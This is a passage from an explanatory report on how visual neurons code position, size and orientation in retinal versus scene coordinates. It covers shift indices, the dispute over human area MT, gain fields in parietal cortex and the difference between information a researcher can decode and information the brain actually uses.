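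The test with the object alone rules out the simpler account that the cells respond to the angle between object and horizon, which is available in the image, like the ratio of two sizes. Since the cells still followed gravity with no horizon in the picture, they probably drew on the sense of balance or on pressure and posture cues from the body, though Emonds and colleagues can't exclude that the edges of the screen helped. The upright test shows that visual cues matter too, because 43 neurons followed the pictured vertical even though the monkey's body signalled a different one.

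Neurons aligned with neither frame may carry a mixture of both. A linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the neurons' responses, judged whether two responses from all 89 neurons came from the same orientation. It was 97% accurate for orientation relative to gravity and 98% for orientation relative to the retina. With only the neurons aligned with neither frame, its accuracy was 89% and 97%, respectively. Retinal orientation can therefore be read from IT, even though more of its individual neurons are aligned with gravity.

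A similar test gave a different result in another part of the monkey brain, the central intraparietal area, which responds to the tilt of surfaces. Rosenberg and Angelaki (2014) recorded from 46 neurons there while tilting monkeys 30° to each side. According to a summary by Emonds and colleagues, the tuning followed the eye in 45 of the 92 tests, fell between eye and gravity in 26, and followed gravity in only 6.

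### Tuning width, invariance and error

The choice of reading also affects what the width of a tuning curve means. At 57 cm, the imaginary size-tuned unit responds at half its maximum or more to objects between 2.5 and 10 cm. If the unit is tuned to image size, the range at 114 cm is 5 to 20 cm, which is twice as wide in centimetres but the same in degrees. If it is tuned to object size, the range stays the same in centimetres and halves in degrees. On the retinal reading, the width measures how much the image can grow or shrink before the response drops, even if the image changes only because the same ball has moved. On the scene reading, it measures how much two balls must differ in size for the unit to respond differently to them.

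A sharply tuned unit can look broadly tuned if its responses are plotted against the wrong variable. Suppose an experimenter mixes equal numbers of trials at the two distances and plots the image-tuned unit's average response against the object's height. The averages for the four objects in the table are 28, 75, 75 and 28%, which form a low, flat-topped curve with no preference between 5 and 10 cm. Plotted against visual angle, the same responses would give the original sharp peak. With orientation, a change of frame shifts the curve without changing its width, but pooling the two head tilts would blur it in the same way. Broad tuning also makes the frames harder to tell apart, and Emonds and colleagues suggest that this is why some neurons matched both.

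A gravity-aligned neuron is invariant to the tilt of the observer, but not to the rotation of the object. If the monkey tilts, the neuron's preference among the objects on the screen stays the same. If the monkey sits still and someone turns the object by the same angle, the response can change greatly, although the object's image turns on the retina in both cases. Emonds and colleagues distinguish this from the familiar idea that higher visual areas gradually discard orientation in order to recognise objects. On the scene reading, the neuron responds consistently to a constant property of the world. Someone who expected it to report retinal orientation would find it unreliable, since the same retinal angle produces different responses at different head tilts. (Whether such constancy is enough to establish what a neuron represents is a further question.)

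The readings disagree most about which responses are errors. A 5 cm ball at 57 cm and a 10 cm ball at 114 cm both cast 5° images, so a unit that prefers 5° at every distance responds fully to both. Both responses are correct if they mean "a 5° image here", but the second misrepresents the larger ball if it means "a 5 cm object here". A unit that adjusts for distance also responds fully to a 5 cm ball at 114 cm. That response is correct about the ball but wrong about the image, which spans only 2.5°.

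In the hallway experiment, Murray and colleagues used the flat discs for calibration and estimated that the activity in V1 corresponded to a radius of 2.9° for the front sphere and 3.5° for the back one. The true radius of each image was 3.25°. If the extent of the activity stands for the size of the image, it was about 11% too small for the front sphere and about 8% too large for the back one. If it stands for the sizes of the spheres in the depicted hallway, the larger value for the back sphere was correct, though the difference was probably too small. If it stands for the participant's real surroundings, the difference was an error, because there were no spheres, only equal patches of light on a screen.

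Two versions of the scene reading can also conflict. When the monkey sat upright before a tilted landscape, the 43 neurons that followed the pictured vertical correctly signaled the object's angle to the visible ground. If their function is to signal its angle to gravity, they were wrong by 25°, the tilt of the picture.

A tuning curve doesn't settle what a unit represents. The unit that always prefers 5° might be an accurate measure of image size or a poor measure of object size. One could avoid attributing errors to it by widening its content to "a 5 cm object at 57 cm, or a 10 cm object at 114 cm, or any other object that spans 5°". It could then be wrong only when something such as a magnifying lens altered the light on its way to the eye, and never about how large a ball is. To justify the narrower content, "a 5 cm object", one would need evidence from outside the tuning curve, such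 as a later process that uses the response to set the width of the animal's grip.

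## Testing whether position tuning follows the eye or the scene

To test position tuning, an experimenter compares a unit's preferred place on the screen before and after an eye movement.

### Mapping the field at two gaze directions

The animal or person looks at a dot in the middle of the screen while the experimenter measures the unit's tuning curve for screen position. Suppose the curve peaks at +5°, 5° to the right of the middle. The dot then moves 10° to the right, the eyes follow, and the experimenter measures the curve again once the eyes are still. Both curves have to use screen coordinates, with zero at the middle of the screen. If the experimenter measured positions for the second curve from the dot's new location, a receptive field fixed to the retina would seem not to have moved.

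The shift index is the change in preferred screen position divided by the change in gaze. For example, a field might prefer +5° before gaze shifts by +10°. If its preferred position moves to +15°, the field has moved with the eye and the index is 10/10 = 1. If the preferred position stays at +5°, the index is 0. If it moves to +11°, the index is 6/10 = 0.6.

Peaks can be hard to locate because experimenters often test only a few positions. In their brain-imaging study *Spatiotopic selectivity of BOLD responses to visual motion in human area MT*, d'Avossa, Tosetti and colleagues (2007) used the whole curve instead. They measured responses with the gaze at the centre of the screen and 10° to either side, and joined the points with straight lines. They then slid the two outer curves in opposite directions until both matched the central curve as closely as possible. The index was the distance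 they slid the curves, divided by 10°.

An index near 0 rules out eye-centred coordinates, but the field could still be fixed to the head, which has not moved. The experimenter therefore has to move the head as well. The table shows where a cell that originally preferred +5° should respond best after each movement.

| Movement | Eye-centred field | Head-centred field | World-centred field |
|---|---|---|---|
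| Eyes turn 10° right, head stays still | +15° | +5° | +5° |
| Head turns 10° right, eyes stay on the central dot | +5° | +15° | +5° |
| Head turns 10° right and carries the eyes with it | +15° | +15° | +5° |

A field that stays put throughout could still be fixed to the trunk, so the last step is to turn or move the whole body.

A test that leaves out eye movements can mislead as easily as one that leaves out head movements. Crespi, Biagi and colleagues (2011), in *Spatiotopic Coding of BOLD Signal in Human Visual Cortex*, discuss neurons in part of MST, a motion area in the monkey brain, that preferred a particular place in the room even when the animal's body moved or turned. The experimenters had not varied gaze directly. When later researchers measured how neurons in the same region responded to the direction of self-motion at different gaze directions, they found no head-centred tuning.

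### Intermediate values and misleading ones

An index of 0.6 may mean that the unit uses a frame between the eye and the head. If so, the same proportion should hold for other eye movements. The preferred position would be 5° plus 0.6 times the gaze direction, which gives −1° when the gaze is 10° to the left and +17° when it is 20° to the right. Several measurements that fall on that line are much better evidence for an intermediate frame than a single shift.

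Noise can also produce intermediate values. To check for this, one can split the data in half, select units by their index in one half, and see whether their index is similar in the other. It should be if the index reflects the unit's coordinates rather than chance. It also helps to exclude units that do not respond reliably to the stimulus, since their index is meaningless.

Poor fixation is more dangerous because it biases the result toward a scene-fixed field. Suppose the dot moves by 10° but the eyes move by only 6°. A field fixed to the retina then moves from +5° to +11°, and dividing by the intended 10° gives an index of 0.6 instead of 1. If the eyes never leave the centre, the index is 0 and the field looks fixed to the scene. Undershooting cannot make a scene-fixed field look retinal, because that field stays in place wherever the eyes point. Experimenters can correct the bias by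 recording eye position and dividing by the distance the eyes actually moved.

The edge of the screen can have a similar effect. Suppose the experimenter can test positions only as far as +15°, and a unit with a retinal field initially responds best at +12°. After a 10° gaze shift, its best position is +22°, beyond the edge. The strongest response the experimenter can record is at +15°, which gives an apparent shift of 3° and an index of 0.3. The edge is also a visible border that falls on a new part of the retina whenever the gaze moves, so a unit may respond to it at one gaze direction and not at another.

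Averaging over different kinds of unit can produce an index that none of the units has. Suppose half the neurons in a block of tissue have retinal fields and half have scene fields, all centred on +5°. A 10° gaze shift moves the retinal fields to +15° and leaves the scene fields at +5°. If the fields are broad, the combined response has a single peak at +10° and the index is 0.5, although every neuron has an index of 0 or 1. Recording from single neurons would reveal the mixture, but brain imaging might not.

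### How much a response reveals about each position

The shift index depends on a tuning curve that keeps its shape as it moves. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, set out four more general criteria for deciding whether a neural response represents a feature. Three of them use information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The outcome of a fair coin toss has an uncertainty, or entropy, of 1 bit. Let *s* be the feature of interest, *r* the response and *n* some other feature. *H*(*s*) is the entropy of the feature, and the mutual information *I*(*s*;*r*) is the amount by which knowing the response reduces it. The criteria are:

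- sensitivity, *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*s*), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes;
- specificity, *I*(*s*;*r*)/*H*(*r*), the share of the response's variability that carries information about the feature;
- invariance, 1 − *I*(*n*;*r*|*s*)/*H*(*r*|*s*), which is 1 if the other feature makes no difference to the response once *s* is held fixed, and 0 if it explains all the variability that remains;
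- functionality, which is whether later processes in the brain use the information.

To see how the information measures work, suppose retinal position and gaze are each −1 or +1, independently and with equal probability, and scene position is their sum. One unit copies the retinal position, and another fires only when scene position is 0.

| Retinal position | Gaze | Scene position | Copying unit | Sum-zero unit |
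|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | silent |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | fires |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | fires |
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 | silent |

Scene position is 0 half the time and −2 or +2 a quarter of the time each, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. If the copying unit reads +1, the scene position is equally likely to be 0 or +2, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. A reading of −1 also leaves 1 bit. The unit therefore carries 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 bit about the scene, as well as 1 bit about retinal position. When the sum-zero unit fires, the scene position is certain, and when it is silent, the position is equally likely to be −2 or +2, which leaves 1 bit. On average 0.5 bit remains, so this unit carries 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit about the scene. It carries no information about retinal position alone, because it fires half the time at each retinal position.

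| Measure | Copying unit | Sum-zero unit |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to retinal position | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitivity to scene position | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Specificity to retinal position | 1 | 0 |
| Specificity to scene position | 1/2 | 1 |
| Information about the scene, retinal position held fixed | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Information about retinal position, scene held fixed | 0.5 bit | 0 bits |
| Information about either position, gaze held fixed | 1 bit | 1 bit |

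The copying unit does carry 0.5 bit about the scene, since someone who saw only its activity could guess the scene position better than chance. But this information comes entirely from the correlation between the two positions, and it disappears when retinal position is held fixed. Pohl and colleagues give a similar example with apples. If red apples tend to be ripe and green ones don't, a neuron that responds only to colour will carry information about ripeness. An experimenter can show that the neuron is responding to colour by using a variety of apple that may be green even when ripe. Showing that an area carries some information about scene position therefore doesn't show that it is a map of the scene.

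When the gaze is fixed, both units distinguish perfectly between the two available positions, as the bottom row of the table shows. The sum-zero unit switches its preferred retinal position when the gaze changes, so only a test that varies the gaze can reveal the switch.

Once retinal position is fixed, the copying unit's response doesn't vary, so the formula for its invariance to gaze gives 0/0. If the unit made random errors on one trial in ten, regardless of gaze, its response would vary, but none of that variability would be due to gaze, so its invariance would be 1. The same unit is a poor candidate for representing the scene, even without errors. When scene position is fixed, retinal position explains all the remaining variability, so the unit's invariance to retinal position is 0.

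A simple correlation would also miss the sum-zero unit's sensitivity to scene position. The unit is silent at both ends of the range, so its firing has no linear correlation with scene position. Researchers often estimate sensitivity by training a decoder, a statistical model that predicts the feature from the response, and a linear decoder would miss this unit too. Pohl and colleagues point out that a decoder gives only a lower bound on sensitivity. Even if it recovers scene position less accurately than retinal position, the response may carry as much information about scene position in a form the decoder cannot extract.

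Functionality requires a different kind of evidence, because deCharms and Zador's imaginary neuron with no axon could meet the other three criteria. The best test is to change the response directly. Salzman and colleagues stimulated neurons in a monkey's motion area and found that the animal's reports of motion shifted towards the neurons' preferred direction. A comparable test for position would be to stimulate the same cells while the animal looked in two different directions, and see whether it reported a stimulus in the same place in the room or in the same position relative to its gaze.

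### Cells that keep their place in space

A few neurons seem to keep their receptive fields in place when the eyes move. Galletti, Battaglini and Fattori (1993) found these "real-position" cells in the monkey's parietal cortex, in an area now called V6. Melcher and Morrone (2015), in *Nonretinotopic visual processing in the brain*, describe their responses as depending on where the stimulus is in space, not where it falls on the retina. Duhamel and colleagues (1997) reported similar neurons in the ventral intraparietal area (VIP). The title of Galletti's paper refers only to head-centred ("craniotopic") coordinates, which is the most that shifting the eyes can establish.

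Reviews disagree about how common neurons tuned to positions in space are. *Maps of Visual Space in Human Occipital Cortex Are Retinotopic, Not Spatiotopic* (Gardner, Merriam and colleagues, 2008) reports that VIP has about as many of them as neurons tuned to positions on the retina. *Perisaccadic Updating of Visual Representations and Attentional States*, which also covers later recordings, calls them "relatively rare" in both VIP and V6. According to *Spatiotopic perceptual maps in humans*, only a small proportion of neurons in V6, VIP and MST showed such tuning, and some studies found none. The existence of these neurons is therefore better established than their number.

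Even a small group of head-centred cells in VIP would matter, because VIP also receives touch signals from around the head. A head-centred map would let an animal match what it sees approaching its face with what it feels there. These cells would be easy to miss in brain imaging if they were mixed with a larger number of eye-centred cells.

### Fields that shift before the eyes move

Some fields shift briefly on the retina around the time of a rapid eye movement, or saccade. Suppose a monkey is looking at the middle of the screen and is about to look at a target at +10°. A cell whose field is now at +5° on the screen will have its field at +15° after the saccade. Duhamel, Colby and Goldberg (1992) found that neurons in the parietal cortex begin to respond to stimuli at this future position shortly before the eyes move. Researchers call this remapping.

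While the eyes are still, before or after a saccade, a cell that remaps has its field at the same place on the retina and a shift index of 1, so remapping does not make it a real-position cell. Gardner and colleagues likewise consider remapping consistent with retinal coordinates during steady gaze. But remapping does make it important when the experimenter maps the field. Just before a saccade, the cell may respond at +15° while the eye is still at 0°, which fits neither a retinal field at +5° nor a scene field at +5°.

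Remapping also occurs in earlier visual areas. Nakamura and Colby (2002) found that more than half the neurons in V3A responded to a stimulus at the future position even though it had disappeared before the saccade. Many of them began responding before the eyes moved. A smaller proportion of neurons showed remapping in the earlier areas V3 and V2. Brain imaging suggests that something similar happens in people. When a stimulus appeared on one side of the gaze and vanished before a saccade that would have put it on the other side, activity also rose in the half of the brain that serves the new side. Melcher and Morrone report that, within the visual cortex, this effect was strongest in V3A and V4 and weakest in V1.

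In V4 and the frontal eye field, receptive fields move towards the target of the saccade rather than to their own future positions. In the example, a field at +5° would move to the right in both cases, so the two patterns would be hard to tell apart from that field alone. A field at +15° would distinguish them, because it would move to +25° if it anticipated its future position but back towards +10° if it moved towards the target.

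### Does human area MT follow the screen?

The most prominent dispute about scene coordinates in the human brain concerns MT, an area that responds strongly to visual motion. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys had shown that MT uses retinal coordinates. d'Avossa and colleagues used fMRI to test whether human MT does too.

In one experiment, three people judged the direction of faint motion in a patch of flickering dots. Each half of the brain normally responds mainly to stimuli on the opposite side of the gaze. When the participants looked at the centre of the screen and the patch appeared 7.5° to one side, MT's response to a patch on its own side was only 26% of its response to one on the opposite side. The researchers then put the patch in the centre of the screen and had the participants look 7.5° to one side or the other. The patch fell on the same parts of the retina as before,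 but the weaker response was now 91% of the stronger one. In V1, the weaker response stayed near zero in both arrangements.

In another experiment, four people kept their eyes on one of three points while moving dots appeared for 15 seconds at one of four places on the screen. The average shift index was 0.99 in V1 and 0.17 in MT, and no value for MT exceeded 0.3. A change in response strength could not account for this, because scaling MT's averaged curves removed only 30% of the mismatch between them, while sliding them removed 90%. Since only the eyes moved, d'Avossa and colleagues described MT's responses as fixed to external space "or at least" to the head.

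They also checked for the obvious artefacts. The eyes never drifted by more than 1°, and fixation was equally steady at all three points. They argued that a problem with the edges of the display should have affected V1 as well, but V1 was unaffected. However, receptive fields are much larger in MT than in V1, so an edge could fall within MT's receptive fields without disturbing the part of V1 that responded to the dots.

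Gardner and colleagues repeated the second experiment with five people and a very similar display, and reached the opposite conclusion. Position tuning followed the retina in all 12 visual areas they tested, including MT, and the shift index was statistically indistinguishable from 1. For example, when one person looked 10° to the left, three of the four patches lay to the right of their gaze, and MT in the left half of their brain responded to three. It responded to two when they looked at the centre and to one when they looked 10° to the right.

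They also used a second index, which compares how badly the responses match when aligned by screen position (*R*ₛ) and by retinal position (*R*ᵣ):

(*R*ₛ − *R*ᵣ)/(*R*ₛ + *R*ᵣ).

It runs from −1 for responses that follow the screen to +1 for responses that follow the retina. A value of 0 means that neither alignment is better. This differs from the shift index, where 0 means that the field did not move on the screen.

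Gardner and colleagues suspected that noise had produced the earlier study's result. Some of their own voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures, seemed to follow the screen. When they selected such voxels using half the data, the index for the other half was centred on 0, while voxels that had followed the retina continued to do so. The voxels with the most reliable responses were also the most clearly retinal. They also noted that the earlier study's MT was much smaller than theirs, at about 0.6 cm³ compared with 2.7 cm³. But they doubted that this explained the disagreement, because they had searched the surrounding cortex and found no reliable responses that followed the screen.

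### The role of attention

The two studies also differed in the tasks they gave people. Gardner and colleagues asked participants to judge which of two brief dimmings of the central cross was darker, and kept the task difficult throughout. In the earlier study, people either judged the moving dots or only had to keep their eyes still. Both groups initially thought that attention was unlikely to matter. Gardner and colleagues reasoned that if someone always attended to the left of the screen, responses in the right half of the brain might follow the screen. But the left half should then also have favoured the left of the screen, and it had favoured the right.

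Crespi and colleagues, who included several of the original researchers, directly tested the effect of attention. Three people saw moving dots for 15 seconds at a time, either with no other task or while watching for brief contrast changes at the fixation point. With no other task, MT's tuning followed position on the screen, and aligning its responses by screen position accounted for 64% of their variance. During the contrast task, MT's tuning followed position on the retina. Tuning in MST, V6 and the object-sensitive area LO switched in the same way, while tuning in V1, V2 and V3 followed the retina in both conditions.

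Noise is an unlikely explanation for the original result. It can push the second index towards 0, but it should not make the index consistently negative. Crespi and colleagues saw the shift towards 0 in the areas that followed the retina, where the index was about 0.8 for averaged responses but only 0.2 to 0.3 for individual voxels. In their simulations, even very broad retinal fields, about 50° wide, looked retinal in 74% of noisy voxels. In one participant they describe in detail, the MT voxels that followed the screen were about as reliable as those that followed the retina.

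It is less clear from this result what attention does. MT's responses may follow the screen, and the central task may hide this by strengthening responses near the point of gaze. When Crespi and colleagues multiplied the no-task responses by a bell-shaped curve centred on the gaze, the shift index rose to 0.52, so this could explain part of the switch. Alternatively, MT may start with retinal responses, and attending to the dots may help convert them into responses that follow the screen. In simulations, strengthening responses away from the gaze produced that pattern only when the researchers also let the direction of gaze alter the strength of the response. Attention alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, and the brain would have to combine it with a signal about where the eyes are pointing.

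The passive condition calls for some caution. The comparison between tasks rests on three people, and the researchers only presumed that these participants attended to the dots when they had no other task. For the new scans, the researchers checked fixation outside the scanner. V1 again serves as a control, since poor fixation should have affected it too, and the part of V1 nearest the centre of gaze stayed clearly retinal. But in one participant, 24% of the reliable voxels across the whole of V1 followed the screen during passive viewing. Crespi and colleagues cite monkey recordings that suggest this could be genuine, but it could also mean that something other than scene coding affected the passive scans.

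### Later evidence on the dispute

Golomb and Kanwisher (2012) looked for scene coordinates using pictures of faces, bodies and objects, and found none anywhere in the visual cortex. They used the second index and also compared patterns of activity across voxels. Melcher and Morrone reply that the pictures appeared only briefly, with half-second blanks between them, and that scene coding may take longer to build up. They add that the index is biased towards the retinal result when there are only three stimulus positions and two gaze directions. Morrone worked on both studies that found scene coordinates in MT. She and Melcher do accept that the pattern analysis should have detected any scene coding in LO.

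An earlier study by McKyton and Zohary (2007) instead found evidence that LO codes positions in the scene. The study used adaptation, the drop in response when a stimulus is repeated. The response in this object-sensitive area fell when an object reappeared at the same place on the screen, even though the eyes had moved in between. The objects stayed in view for 12 seconds, which fits the suggestion that scene coding is slow.

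Duration cannot explain the switch that Crespi and colleagues found, because the dots lasted 15 seconds in both conditions. It could still explain some of the negative results, including the one for MT, where Gardner and colleagues showed the dots for only 3 seconds and also directed attention to the centre. An experiment that varied duration and attention independently, while tracking eye position in the scanner, could separate their effects.

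Knapen (2020), in *Topographic connectivity reveals task-dependent retinotopic processing throughout the human brain*, used the pattern of activity across V1 to explain activity elsewhere in the brain. He found retinotopic responses in the hippocampus and other regions traditionally associated with memory. This makes it less likely that scene organisation simply replaces retinal organisation at later stages. But retinotopic organisation alone does not establish the reference frame, so these regions could still contain neurons whose receptive fields stay fixed in the scene when the eyes move.

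## Implicit and explicit coding of scene position

Even if every neuron's receptive field moves with the eyes, the neurons together may still specify where an object is in the scene. Researchers often say that such a population codes scene position implicitly, or that one brain area explicitly codes information that is only implicit in another. "Implicit" and "explicit" each have two meanings here, and a claim can be true under one meaning but false under the other.

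### Two meanings of "explicit"

In the first meaning, position is implicit when it depends on which unit is active, and explicit when the signal itself includes it. Some old country houses have a row of servants' bells, one for each room. If the bells all sound the same, they code the room implicitly, because a servant has to see which bell is moving and know which room it serves. A note that reads "drawing room" is explicit. Most feature maps are implicit in this sense, because a cell's firing rate doesn't include the cell's coordinates. A plain image file that lists brightness values in a fixed order is also implicit, whereas an entry such as "row 3, column 5, brightness 80" is explicit.

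The second meaning concerns the work needed to recover a piece of information. In his book *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr defined a representation as a formal system that makes certain kinds of information explicit. Numerals were one of his examples. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary. Both identify the number completely, but it is easy to recognize powers of ten in decimal and powers of two in binary.

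Kirsh (1990), in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?*, tied explicitness to how readily a system can access the information. He later proposed measuring it by the amount of computation needed to extract the information. "The fifth root of 3125" and "5" pick out the same number, but the first is less explicit because the reader has to find the root. Someone who has memorised the powers of five needs less computation, so explicitness also depends on the reader. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) likewise treats explicitness as a matter of degree, but also requires the information to meet a condition on its structure.

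A note that reads "the room whose number is the fifth root of 3125" is explicit in the first sense but not very explicit in the second. For a servant who knows the system, the bell is implicit in the first sense and explicit in the second. A V1 cell is like the bell. The position of its receptive field is implicit in which cell fires, but a later neuron can recover that position by taking input from that cell. From here on, this report uses only the second sense, in which a variable is explicit if a stated simple readout recovers it and implicit if it is present but needs further computation.

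According to Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, researchers usually call an operation "simple" if neural networks perform it easily. Examples are a weighted sum, which multiplies each neuron's response by a fixed number and adds the results, and linear classification, which checks whether such a sum exceeds a threshold. By this standard, the cells that carry signals out of the eye represent a face only implicitly, since finding the face would take many steps, while the inferotemporal cortex represents it explicitly, because some of its neurons fire strongly whenever a face is present. Thomson and Piccinini caution that this standard comes from research on sensory systems and may not suit the motor cortex, which sends its output to muscles and spinal circuits.

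A code that involves many neurons can still be explicit. In the monkey's motor cortex, for example, Georgopoulos and colleagues found neurons that each fired most before hand movements in a particular direction. Thomson and Piccinini describe this as an explicit code for the arm's velocity, although working out the velocity requires the firing rates of many neurons.

Implicit information also differs from missing information. If a single spot of light appears in a dark room, its direction relative to the head cannot be computed from its retinal position alone, because the eyes could be pointing anywhere. The brain also needs a signal about eye position. If a population of neurons carries both signals, scene position is at least implicit in its activity.

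### Gain fields in parietal cortex

Andersen, Essick and Siegel (1985) found neurons that carry both signals in area 7a, part of the monkey's posterior parietal cortex. The monkeys looked at different points on a screen while the researchers presented a stimulus at the same place on the retina each time. The receptive fields stayed at the same retinal positions, but the strength of the response changed systematically with gaze. For many neurons, the response *r* was roughly a product:

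*r* = *f*(retinal position) × *g*(eye position).

Here *f* is an ordinary retinal tuning curve, and *g* is a gain that scales the whole curve up or down. Researchers call this arrangement a gain field. The table shows the responses, in spikes per second, of an imaginary neuron that responds best to a stimulus 10° to the right on the retina. Its gain rises as the eyes turn right.

| Gaze | Gain | Stimulus at 0° on the retina | At 10° | At 20° |
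|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° left | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 1 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 10° right | 1.5 | 30 | 60 | 30 |

Every row peaks at 10°, so the preferred screen position moves exactly as far as the gaze and the shift index is 1. The neuron's response alone is a poor indicator of scene position. An object 10° to the right of the head's midline falls at 20°, 10° and 0° on the retina as the gaze moves from left to right, so the neuron fires 10, 40 and 30 spikes per second. A response of 20 spikes per second could also come from three different combinations of gaze and retinal position.

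Adding a second neuron with the same retinal tuning but the opposite gain resolves part of the ambiguity. Suppose its gain is 1.5 when the eyes are 10° to the left, 1 when they are straight ahead and 0.5 when they are 10° to the right. If the first neuron fires at 30 and the second at 10, the ratio of 3 to 1 shows that the eyes are 10° to the right. Dividing 30 by the first neuron's gain gives 20, so the stimulus is at either 0° or 20° on the retina. A third neuron with a different preferred position could distinguish between these two positions. The population therefore contains the information, but this procedure uses division, which is not a weighted sum.

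In a review of research on parietal cortex, Andersen (1989) described area 7a as combining eye position with visual input to produce head-centred representations of space. This description applies to the neurons as a group, because the receptive fields of individual cells remain retinal.

Zipser and Andersen (1988) supported it with an artificial neural network. Its input units carried the retinal position of a stimulus and the position of the eye, and its output units had to give the stimulus's position relative to the head. The researchers did not prescribe the responses of the layer of hidden units in between. They trained the network by back-propagation, which repeatedly adjusted the connection strengths to reduce the output error. After training, many hidden units had retinal receptive fields and responses that varied in strength with eye position, much like the neurons in area 7a.

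This result shows that gain fields can arise in a system that converts retinal positions into head-centred ones. It is weaker evidence that area 7a performs that conversion, because training a network on another task that depends on both retinal position and eye position might produce similar units. The model also differs from the brain at the next stage. It needed output units for head-centred position, whereas recordings have shown that real-position cells exist but not that they are common.

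### Why adding the signals is not enough

Head-centred direction is retinal position plus eye position, so it may not be obvious why gain fields, which multiply, are needed. To see what multiplication contributes, suppose again that retinal position *x* and gaze *e* can each be −1 or +1, and that scene position is their sum.

Consider first a population in which every unit adds the two signals. Each response is some function of *x* plus some function of *e*, and so is any weighted sum of the responses. The readout *R* must therefore have the form

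*R*(*x*, *e*) = *A*(*x*) + *B*(*e*).

Setting *A*(*x*) = *x* and *B*(*e*) = *e* gives a scene position of −2, 0, 0 or +2. This number could be enough to control something that varies steadily with direction, such as how far to turn.

A map of the scene needs something different, namely units that each respond to a particular position. Suppose one of them should give a response of 1 when the scene position is 0 and no response otherwise. Adding the readout for the two cases in which *x* and *e* are equal gives

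*R*(−1, −1) + *R*(+1, +1) = *A*(−1) + *B*(−1) + *A*(+1) + *B*(+1).

The two cases in which they differ contain the same four terms, so

*R*(−1, −1) + *R*(+1, +1) = *R*(−1, +1) + *R*(+1, −1).

The unit should respond with 0 in both cases on the left and 1 in both cases on the right. That would require 0 + 0 = 1 + 1, which is impossible no matter how many additive units there are. A threshold doesn't help, because both values on the right would have to exceed it and neither value on the left could. The right-hand total would then be larger than the left-hand one, but the two must be equal.

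The additive population therefore makes scene position explicit as a number but not as a map. Anyone claiming that a variable is explicit has to specify both the form of the output and the operation the readout may use.

Units that respond to products of *x* and *e* remove the obstacle. The most direct solution uses one unit that fires only when *x* is −1 and *e* is +1, and another that fires only when *x* is +1 and *e* is −1. A unit that adds their responses then fires only when the scene position is 0. Less selective units also work, such as a gain-field unit whose response is (2 + *x*) × (2 + *e*), combined with one unit that signals *x* and another that signals *e*.

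| *x* | *e* | Scene position | Gain-field response *r* | Readout: 2.5 + *x* + *e* − *r*/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | +2 | 9 | 0 |

The gain-field unit prefers retinal position +1 at both gazes, responding with 3 rather than 1 at one gaze and 9 rather than 3 at the other, so its position tuning looks entirely retinal. Of the other two units, one carries only retinal position and the other only gaze. A weighted sum of the three, plus a constant, still produces a unit tuned to scene position.

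The effect of one signal needs to depend on the other, and multiplication is only one way to achieve this. A unit could add the two signals and fire only if the total exceeds a threshold, so that it responds only when both are +1. Similarly, the hidden units in Zipser and Andersen's network added their inputs and passed the total through an S-shaped function, which can approximate a product over part of its range.

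Some scene properties require this kind of interaction even to be read out as a single number. For small angles, an object's physical size is proportional to its visual angle multiplied by its distance. If the angle and distance can each be 1 or 2, the four possible sizes are 1, 2, 2 and 4. A weighted sum of an additive population's responses cannot equal the size, because 1 + 4 is not equal to 2 + 2. It could equal the logarithm of the size.

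### One population, several coordinate frames

Pouget and Sejnowski (1997) proposed that parietal neurons act as basis functions, a set of functions whose weighted sums can approximate a wide range of other functions. For example, a weighted sum of enough sine waves can approximate almost any sound waveform. Pouget and Sejnowski modelled each neuron's response as a bell-shaped function of retinal position multiplied by an S-shaped function of eye position. If enough of these neurons cover different retinal positions and ranges of gaze, a later neuron can approximate any smooth function of retinal and eye position by taking a weighted sum of their responses.

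Two later neurons could therefore read the same population with different weights, so that one was tuned to a head-centred position and the other to a retinal position. Pouget and Sejnowski regard this as an advantage, because the population is not committed to any one coordinate frame. They also connect it to hemineglect, a condition in which people with damage to one side of the brain tend to ignore things on the opposite side. Hemineglect can affect more than one frame at once, which would make sense if the damage affected a population that served them all. But natural brain damage is often extensive, so it could instead have affected several separate maps.

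If this account is right, the question of whether area 7a contains a retinal map or a scene map may have no single answer. Both positions are explicit in the sense that a weighted sum of the neurons' responses can recover either one, just as a linear classifier could read both gravitational and retinal orientation from the inferotemporal neurons that Emonds and colleagues recorded. Even if every neuron had a shift index of 1, both positions could still be recoverable from the population, because the index describes each neuron separately.

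This flexibility requires many neurons. Ten retinal positions and ten eye positions along a horizontal line make 100 combinations. Adding ten vertical positions for each makes 10,000, and adding ten horizontal and ten vertical head positions makes a million. Broad tuning reduces the number of neurons needed to cover these combinations, but each new variable still multiplies that number.

### Decoding and use

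Even if researchers can decode scene position from a population of neurons, the brain may not do so. The researchers choose how to weight the responses, and there may be no neuron that combines them in the same way.

The example with two retinal positions and two gazes shows that successful decoding may establish little. Once the population includes *x*, *e* and any one unit that combines them non-additively, a weighted sum plus a constant can produce any pattern of responses across the four cases. This includes patterns that correspond to no single scene position, such as firing in every case except when both signals are −1. In larger populations, many kinds of non-additive mixing will also make scene position decodable, whatever purpose the mixing serves. The same problem affects probes in artificial networks.

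Thomson and Piccinini therefore require that a signal guide the animal's behaviour before it counts as a sensory representation. Signals in area MT meet this requirement for motion. The evidence includes Salzman and colleagues' stimulation experiments. Newsome and Paré (1988) also found that chemically inactivating the area severely impaired judgements about motion without impairing other visual judgements. From such experiments, Thomson and Piccinini conclude that neuroscientists observe and manipulate representations as they do neurons. *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* disputes this, arguing that representations are still best understood as things a theory posits. On either view, such interventions are better evidence than decoding that the animal uses a signal.

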